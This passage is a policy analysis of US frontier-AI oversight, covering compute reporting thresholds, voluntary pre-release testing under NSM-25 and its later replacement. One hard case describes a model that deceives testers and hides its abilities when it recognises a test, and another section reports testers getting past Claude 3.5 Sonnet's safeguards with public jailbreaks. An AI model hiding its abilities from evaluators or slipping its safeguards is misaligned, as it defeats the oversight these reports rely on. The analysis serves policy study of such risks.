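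These thresholds were high. BIS observed in September 2024 that the threshold for general models was above "all or virtually all models in use". Biden had aimed at the next generation of models and the few companies that could afford to build them.

### Four hard cases

**A small model distilled from a large one.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's skill at low cost. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The developer would not have had to report that model, even if it was good at hacking. The order does not mention the computing power used by the larger model. Even if officials had counted the operations needed to generate the training text, a large model with 400 billion parameters would have added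 only about 1.2 × 10^25, leaving the total below the threshold.

A company that had trained the teacher model above the computing threshold would already have been reporting, and BIS could have asked about the small model under its loosely worded question on other risks. A separate company that distilled someone else's model would not have had to report. Some state legislators have tried to close this gap with spending thresholds. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no computing threshold and instead covers developers that spent at least $100 million in total over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. That would cover a large company's small models, but not those of a small company.

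An employer's program for ranking job applicants typically learns from a narrow set of records, does one task, and takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. Its developer did not have to report it, however unfair its rankings were. Biden addressed hiring discrimination elsewhere in the order, mainly through civil rights law.

If the program ran on a general model above the threshold, that model's developer had to report the model because of its size. The order did not at first require companies to report tests for bias, because the interim list of test subjects did not include discrimination. It could have been added later, since the order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for, and BIS copied that definition into its proposed rule.

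Suppose a company sells a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and some users become isolated or harm themselves. The reporting duty fell on model developers, so a company that built its chatbot on another firm's model did not have to report. A company that trained its own model had to report only if the training used more than 10^26 operations.

The definition is less clear on this case. A chatbot with tens of millions of vulnerable users could arguably pose a serious risk to "national public health or safety", and the three named dangers are only examples. But a smaller model would still have fallen below the interim threshold. The developer of a larger model would have had to file results on weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication, none of which would show whether conversations with the chatbot harmed lonely teenagers.

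A model that deceives its testers closely matches the third danger named in the order. If training it took more than 10^26 operations, the developer had to report the model's training, ownership and security. The early reports might have omitted evidence of the deception, because deception was not one of the four interim test subjects. A developer whose model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train, just below the threshold, did not have to report anything, even if it had found the model deceiving its engineers.

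Deception also makes the reports on models above the training-compute threshold less reliable. Officials would have received the results of the company's own tests, and a model that recognized it was being tested and hid its abilities could have produced a reassuring result. The number of operations used to train such a model is one of the few facts about it that its behavior cannot distort.

### Whether compute still identifies risky models

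Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, with data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that these included some of the most capable models in the industry, and that many had used far fewer operations. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better training methods, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

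If Biden's interim threshold had still applied in 2026, most of a leading developer's new models would therefore have fallen below it. Adding the later stages of training would not have changed this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's clarification that its figures already included reinforcement learning.

The statement leaves open, however, whether the strongest models exceeded the threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also sketched how fast the threshold could lose its meaning. If a model of Fable's ability once needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer can now match it with 10^26. These numbers are an outsider's guesses, but it is hard to dispute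 that increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold when training methods improve faster than developers increase the computation used for each model.

Many people had expected the opposite problem, that a computing threshold would cover too many models. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on AI safety, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned that as computing advanced, more models could pass the threshold and the law could cover more developers than legislators intended. The law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. Biden had likewise ordered regular updates, so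 if his order's threshold became outdated, the Commerce Department would have been partly responsible for failing to revise it.

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to cut the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its level, according to 自由時報. The 400-billion-parameter model above would far exceed the new threshold, and a model with 70 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens would just exceed it, at 1.05 × 10^25 operations. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Donald Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that his estimate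 doesn't fit most of Anthropic's models, though it could be right for the largest models at some companies.

Lowering the model threshold would also require a lower cluster threshold. A cluster with a tenth of the reportable capacity needs about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% use, which is slow enough to discourage most developers, but only 29 days to perform 10^25. If 10^25 operations are enough to train a dangerous model, a government that watches only the largest clusters will miss the training run. backslashN's post raises this concern about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters.

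Even so, compute has advantages over any test of ability as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so officials can ask about security before there are any weights to steal. They can also check the figure against the chips used and their running time. A test of ability requires at least a partly trained model and has to be designed separately for each danger. Executive Order 14409, for example, selects models by a classified benchmark of cyber ability, which would not identify a model whose main strength was biology.

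Large developers may also keep their lead as methods improve. As Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new training methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. To the extent that real methods behave like this, a university laboratory cannot catch up simply by copying a leading company's discoveries. This supports a threshold of some kind, but doesn't help much in choosing between 10^26 and 10^25.

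Compute may now work better for selecting companies than for selecting models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI. Spending on that scale distinguishes a company from small developers, however efficiently it trains each model. A government could use total spending to decide which companies to question, then ask about all their capable models, including distilled ones, but it would still miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

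How low the threshold should be depends on what developers above it must do. Sacks's objection is strong if every developer above 10^25 operations must pay for months of safety testing, but much weaker if they only have to send a short notice. BIS had already separated the notice from the detailed questions in its 2024 proposal. Officials could have set a low threshold for the notice and asked most of the questions only about models that warranted them.

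## Testing by agreement under the 2024 National Security Memorandum

Executive Order 14110 made developers report the results of their own safety tests. To check those results, officials had to test the models themselves, ideally before release, but the order did not require any company to hand over a model. President Joe Biden addressed this problem in NSM-25, the National Security Memorandum on AI that he signed on October 24, 2024. The memorandum divided the testing between civilian and security agencies and allowed companies to refuse it.

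### What a memorandum can and cannot do

A national security memorandum is a president's written instruction to the departments that deal with defense, intelligence and related matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), such directives became an important source of policy after the Second World War, and different administrations have given them different names. Many stay secret for years or decades, but Biden published NSM-25 except for a classified annex. Galvin (2024) reviewed the available directives in *Overlooked Orders* and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy, so NSM-25's subject was less unusual than it may seem.

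A memorandum, like an executive order, stays in force under a new president until he changes or revokes it, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*. It must also rest on a power the president has, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Biden could tell the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a testing team without a new statute because the agency already answered to him. To make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over an unreleased model, he would have needed a law that applied to them, and he cited none in NSM-25. He addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and not to any company.

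The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an outside group could not use it to sue an agency that skipped a test. It came with no new money. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar weakness in the memorandum's passages on power lines and data centers, where the White House could try to persuade others but had "limited ability to command".

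### The aims and the division of work

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to help build international rules for the technology. Testing came under the first objective but also served the second. CSIS reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that agencies would adopt AI faster if they were confident it was safe.

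The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments, and it sets no computing threshold. This looser definition could work for a voluntary program because no company needed to know whether it had a legal duty.

Biden gave each agency its own tasks and deadlines:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
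| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | April 22, 2025 (180 days) |
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 (120 days) |
| Department of Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 (120 days) |
| Department of Energy | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | April 22, 2025 (180 days) |
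| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | May 22, 2025 (210 days) |
| AISI and Department of Energy | Send the president their first annual reports on test results | July 21, 2025 (270 days) |

All of these dates fell after Biden left office. The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that most of the memorandum's deadlines would too, which left much of the work to the next administration's discretion.

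AISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, became the industry's main contact in government. It was to lead unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction. Its tests of the first two models had to look for four abilities:

- helping with offensive cyber operations;
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
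- carrying out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automating the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

AISI could add other risks to the list. Biden also directed it to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate" in its voluntary testing, but set no deadline or number of models for that work. Even the two-model target was "subject to private sector cooperation", so if every developer had refused, AISI could have complied with the memorandum without testing any models.

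Testing is divided between civilian and classified testers because some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model has correctly answered a question about nuclear weapons design, a tester has to know the answer, and much of that information is secret and controlled by the Department of Energy. The NSA likewise knows about attack methods that do not appear in any public benchmark. Civilian testers can work with public material and discuss their results freely with a company's engineers, but their tests may miss the most dangerous knowledge.

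Chemical and biological testing needed both groups. It also carried a diplomatic risk, because a government that measures how well a model can help design a pathogen may look as if it is developing weapons. Biden therefore told the agencies to include safeguards in their plan so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive capabilities.

To keep the results together, Biden told all agencies that tested AI systems for safety to share their findings with AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations for reducing the risk, but it could not make the developer follow them. Autonomy was the only named risk for which AISI had no partner for classified testing, perhaps because no security agency had obvious secret knowledge about it.

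### The agreements and the task force

Most of the arrangements for testing already existed before the memorandum. AISI had started work in February 2024, following Biden's 2023 order, and on August 29, eight weeks before the memorandum, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each agreement, AISI would receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the company would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and AISI would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

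The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. Their terms are mostly unknown. A spokesperson for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AISI's parent agency, declined to share them because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore could not tell how far ahead of a release a company had to give AISI its model, or whether the company could stop AISI from publishing a result.

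The memorandum's clearest product was a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which AISI set up on November 20, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* explicitly links it to Biden's instructions. AISI chaired it, and the first members came from the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Homeland Security and Energy (including ten national laboratories). They were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess risks jointly, and run red-teaming exercises on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

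The task force gave AISI, a small civilian office, regular access to people who knew about real threats. CSIS quotes a senior official calling the memorandum "a formal charter" for AISI. That seems a fair description of AISI's standing within the government, since other agencies now had written orders to work with it. But its access to models came from the August agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have ended regardless of the memorandum.

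### The two joint tests of 2024

That year, AISI and the UK institute published the results of two joint tests of unreleased models. The first was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The second was of OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5. The first test was clearly not a result of NSM-25. The second may have counted toward the two-model target, but NIST did not mention the memorandum when it announced the results.

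The institutes tested both models' biological, cyber, and software and AI development skills, but tested the strength of safeguards only in Sonnet. They ran separate tests and compared each model with several others already available. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and everything that had happened so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual environment and included the output in the next message. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first practiced on a separate set of tasks to fix faults in their own prompts and tools.

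For the American cyber test, AISI used 40 public challenges from professional hacking contests, in which competitors break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved in the main score if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
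|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet trailed by only one of the 40 hacking challenges. o1's 45% score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so even a ten-point lead is uncertain. However, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them solved.

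The o1 results also show how rushed such testing can be. OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adapt their software to help the model recover from errors. They warned that a better-optimized version might score higher on many of the tests. Some published figures also conflict. NIST's summary gives o1 36% on the UK institute's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, behind the best comparison model's 46%, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives both models 46%.

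In biology, AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. In most categories, Sonnet scored well below human experts with doctorates. When testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 also improved with these tools. The UK institute did not publish its own biological findings for either model.

The most worrying result was that AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The UK institute also routinely got past the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, treated the biological and safeguard results together as alarming in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. NIST was more restrained, noting that other models had the same weakness and that companies may have further protections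 against misuse.

The advocacy group was right to take the jailbreaks seriously, but the biological result does not show that Sonnet could help an amateur make a weapon. AISI compared the model with other models and with experts, and did not measure how much it helped untrained people. Its questions covered general laboratory skills that are useful for medicine as well as for weapons. The tests are not grounds for reassurance either, because the testers had access for only a limited period and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. A determined user with more time might have got more out of the model.

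Both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release. Ben Buchanan's stated aim for the reporting duty, to know that systems were safe before release, was much more ambitious.

NSA experts took part in the o1 test. With colleagues from the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, they read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model's strengths might carry over to real attacks. This is a modest but concrete example of the cooperation Biden wanted, although the challenges were public.

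AISI also joined the UK and Singaporean institutes in testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. The institutes used ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, reading and multilingual ability, some of which they knew were too easy. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run tests together rather than to discover anything new about the model.

### The government's own use of AI

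On the same day as the memorandum, the White House published a companion document on how agencies may use AI in national security systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It bans some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, or removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It labels others "high-impact", such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. Agencies had 180 days to begin assessing the risks of high-impact uses, testing the systems in realistic conditions and ensuring human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices if, for example, they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, as CSIS explains.

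These rules bind the government as a user of AI and expressly exclude everyone else's use. If the Pentagon bought a commercial model to sort intelligence reports, the framework would govern that use, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether the model was fit for it. AISI's tests concerned what the same model might do in the hands of the public. The framework does not address whether a company should release its next model, and a developer that never sold to the government could ignore it.

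### What voluntary access achieved

The testing program continued under President Donald Trump. NSM-25 remained in force until he replaced it on June 5, 2026, and AISI, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept testing models. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements because of work by CAISI and the UK institute. OpenAI described one part of this work, a July 2025 collaboration to find and fix weaknesses in products such as ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf. Companies evidently changed products because of what outside testers told them, although the evidence comes from the companies and the testers themselves.

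By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do without first having to get around its safeguards. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic remained partners under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

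The voluntary design had drawbacks. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came 20 months after the first two, and nothing in NSM-25 could have made them come sooner. A participating company could still withhold a model, supply an early version, or go ahead with a release that the testers thought unwise. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for its next test also has a reason to soften its public criticism of that company. AISI published the embarrassing finding about Sonnet's safeguards, so there is little sign that this happened in 2024, but the arrangement did nothing to prevent it.

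The public saw only a small part of the work. Biden required annual reports on the test results, but they were to go to the president and other officials. NIST announced a total of more than 40 evaluations but did not list the models or the findings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent would be dangerous, but that does not explain why the public could not read the agreements.

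Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, called the 2024 agreements "just the start". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AISI's wide expertise would help test the company's models rigorously before widespread deployment, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Anthropic had an interest in voluntary testing succeeding, particularly as California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development. But Clark's point about expertise is a good one, because a useful test needs both the developer's closer knowledge of its own model and the government's greater knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers.

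The immature science was another reason to start with voluntary testing. In its accounts of both joint tests, NIST described AI safety as a new and rapidly evolving field and called the findings preliminary. If officials had made the 2024 tests a binding standard, companies would have had to meet benchmarks that could not distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one. Testers would also have found it harder to get help with a faulty early test from the engineers of a company they were trying to regulate.

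These arguments are stronger against requiring models to pass a test than against requiring developers to give the government access. Congress could have required developers to let government scientists examine their models without settling which tests to run or whether a model could be released. Biden could not easily have done this alone, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) might not cover experiments on an unreleased model, and a company fighting a demand for access in court would have been a poor research partner. Without a new statute, asking developers for access was probably the only workable way to begin.

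## How oversight by presidential order was revoked, replaced and left to expire

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024. But the order was only one part of the oversight system Joe Biden had built, and some parts are easier to undo than others.

| Layer | Who can end it, and how | What happened |
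|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Any later president, by signing another order | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| NSM-25 | Any later president, by signing another directive | Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 |
| Proposed rules on AI developers and cloud customers | The Commerce Department, by not finishing them | Neither was final when Trump took office |
| Testing agreements with companies | Either side | The Commerce Department kept them and added more |
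| Section 705 of the DPA | Congress, by failing to extend it | It lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and now runs to December 11, 2026 |
| A permanent statute on frontier AI | Congress, by passing a repeal | None existed |

A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove than a proposed one, because an agency that wants to repeal a final rule must normally go through notice and comment again and give reasons that a court can review. However, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. In early 2025, the act covered rules dating back to the previous August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, so Congress could have used the act to cancel even a very quick final version.

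### The revocation and the review of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". It told three White House advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order, including policies and rules. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so. Trump's stated reason was that Biden's requirements burdened AI companies and would hold back innovation. He did not require the reviewers to publish their findings.

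The reporting survey of January 2024 lost its purpose, but BIS kept the legal power to send surveys. That power comes from section 705 and from President Barack Obama's 2012 order delegating it, which Trump left in place. BIS could have sent AI developers another questionnaire the next day, but it no longer had an instruction to do so, and there is no public sign that it has sent one. BIS continues to survey other industries. In November 2026, it and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America.

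The proposed rule on quarterly reports did not need to be formally withdrawn, because proposed rules are not binding. BIS had presented it as a way to carry out Biden's order, so once the order was gone, any official who wanted to finalize the rule would have had to write a new justification.

The rule on foreign cloud customers rested on two presidential orders, only one of which was revoked. Trump signed the order that remained in effect on January 19, 2021, directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order added the reports on foreigners training large AI models, and its revocation removed the presidential backing for that requirement. The department had proposed both parts together in January 2024, but it appears never to have issued a final version. Even the part Trump had asked for has therefore been unfinished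 for years, which suggests that the change of president was not the only obstacle.

### NSM-25 outlived the order behind it

NSM-25, the National Security Memorandum on AI, stayed in effect when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. People often assume otherwise because Biden had commissioned the memorandum in that order. But a directive does not lapse when a president revokes the order that called for it, and NSM-25 was not on the list of documents that Trump cancelled.

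In Executive Order 14148, Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days, until early March 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including NSM-25, and recommend which to rescind. NSM-25 remained in force for another 15 months.

Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026 with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework on how agencies may use AI in national security systems.

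### What changed between the two memoranda

Biden addressed NSM-25 to a group of officials that included the secretary of commerce, who oversees CAISI. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials and left the secretary out. NSPM-11 gives CAISI no task. It also ended the requirement that other agencies send CAISI their test results, and it ended the annual reports to the president.

In NSPM-11, Trump assigned AI testing to the security agencies. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for evaluating AI systems. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication. Other officials were to plan a test range for national security uses. This work is meant to establish whether a system works, and stays secure, when a soldier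 or an analyst relies on it. The tests in NSM-25 were mostly meant to find out how a model might help someone make a pathogen or hack a power company.

CAISI could continue its work on that second problem because its access to models came from agreements with companies. Three days earlier, Trump had also set up a separate review of some new models through Executive Order 14409. But after June 5, the main presidential directive on AI and national security no longer called for civilian testing of biological or chemical risks, or of what models can do without human direction.

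NSPM-11 focuses much more than its predecessor on the government's suppliers. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also be able to bring in the best models quickly from several vendors. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including those on which it is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

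There is a good reason to ban remote interference, because a commander can't rely on a system that its maker might switch off during an operation. The contract penalty is harder to defend, because a "pattern of conduct" is a vague test and losing all defense and intelligence work is a severe punishment. A developer could violate the policy by reserving the right to suspend its model when it finds misuse, or by insisting on installing an urgent safety fix without waiting for approval. Companies that want government business now have a reason not to ask for these rights.

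Biden's framework had forbidden agencies to remove human control from critical nuclear decisions, a ban that NSPM-11 does not contain. Trump instead told the secretary of war to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. He also required systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. That definition is sensible and broader than Biden's focus on a few critical decisions, but it does not specify who must approve a strike or how much time that person must have. Those requirements depend on the updated directive, which the secretary can change again without the president.

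Biden's framework and Trump's NSPM-11 both include commitments to respect civil liberties. Biden's framework banned particular uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. In NSPM-11, Trump forbade the security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban covers only what other law already bans, so it adds little where that law is permissive or unclear. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance, but they also have the strongest interest in using the system.

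Trump cancelled the old safeguards in June, before the new ones existed. The budget director and a committee on national security systems had until September 3, 2026, to issue a more detailed policy on governing AI in those systems. Trump asked for the policy to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. A classified annex was due the same day.

In the memorandum, Trump justified the change by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* added that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

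The complaint about bureaucracy is partly fair, since assessing and testing each high-impact use takes staff and time, but Biden had anticipated it by allowing waivers. The record offers little support for the complaint about vendors. NSM-25 had directed officials to simplify purchasing so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, when NSM-25 was still in force. The fact sheet does not identify the ideological mandates. They may be the passages on discrimination and privacy, which were a small part of a document mostly about weapons, spies and chips.

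### The expiry date in the Defense Production Act

Biden's reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which has contained a sunset clause since 1950. Most of its powers end on a fixed date unless Congress extends them. According to the Congressional Research Service, four provisions are exempt. They include section 708, the antitrust defense for agreements between companies, but not section 705, the power to demand information. If Congress let the non-exempt powers expire, a president could still use section 708 to help AI developers agree on safety measures, but could no longer use section 705 to demand information from them.

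The Act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress had extended the Act by five or six years in each of the two previous rounds, but this deadline fell at the start of a government shutdown. The powers returned on November 12, when Trump signed the law that reopened the government (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). That law extended them only to January 30, 2026. The annual defense policy act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025), then extended them to September 30, 2026.

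Congress met the next deadline, but again with only a short extension. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of a stopgap spending bill, changed the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The House passed the bill 370 to 48 with the extension included, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a summary by the trade association ASA. Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of early December 2026, section 705 will expire again within days unless Congress extends it.

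These short extensions would have caused trouble for Biden's reporting system even if Trump had kept it. One of the quarterly notices that BIS had proposed would have been due on October 15, 2025, two weeks into the lapse. A company that missed it could have argued that nobody had the power to demand it, and BIS would have had a weak case until mid-November. Companies might well have filed anyway, since they knew that Congress would probably restore the Act. But a reporting duty that depends on companies' guesses about Congress is a poor way to monitor training runs that may last only a few months.

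Congress may still support the Act despite letting it lapse. The only other lapse of the past 40 years ran from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the Gulf War, and Congress revived the Act afterwards. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The sunset clause gives legislators a regular chance to rewrite the law, and some are trying to do so.

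### What the reform bill would change

On April 15, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, with the same increase for officials who leak what companies submit. The higher amount equals about 80 seconds of Anthropic's reported spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

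The bill's more important change is to narrow the president's power to demand information. The president can now demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. The committee's text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), deletes "or appropriate, in his discretion", so the information would have to be necessary or, for industry studies, "essential". Biden's lawyers had relied on the breadth of the current wording. Under the new wording, BIS would have found it much harder to justify its open-ended question about any risks of concern to national security, though it could probably still have asked whether thieves could steal a model that the armed forces use.

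The bill would also send every legal challenge to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A developer could get an authoritative ruling sooner than by starting in a trial court, but could no longer look for a sympathetic judge in Texas or California. Officials could not use section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, which would limit any attempt to survey a chatbot's users.

Other changes would limit the president's power to direct contracts and materials. The president could use it only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare emergencies freely and dozens are in force, so this condition would be fairly easy to meet. A stricter limit would bar the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180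 days. A plan to ration advanced chips to developers that met safety terms could then last about 18 months at most.

The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, whose fields would include AI, within the government's DPA committee. It would not require AI developers to report anything.

No senator had introduced a matching bill by August 13, so the reform's best chance is probably the annual defense policy bill. A text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would use that bill to make the same changes to section 705. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212. *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026) gives the date as July 22. Members had attached a renewal of the Act through 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). At that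 point Senate Democrats were keeping the Senate's version off the floor because of the war with Iran and the growth in defense spending, so the future of the government's power to question AI companies now depends partly on a dispute that has almost nothing to do with AI.

### Whether security law was the weak point

Most of the evidence suggests that the 2023 reporting duty was short-lived because it depended on an executive order, rather than because security law is a fragile basis for oversight. Trump ended the duty by revoking the order, and he could have done that whatever statute it cited, including consumer protection law. The same revocation cancelled Biden's instructions on workers, consumers and civil rights, most of which had nothing to do with the Defense Production Act.

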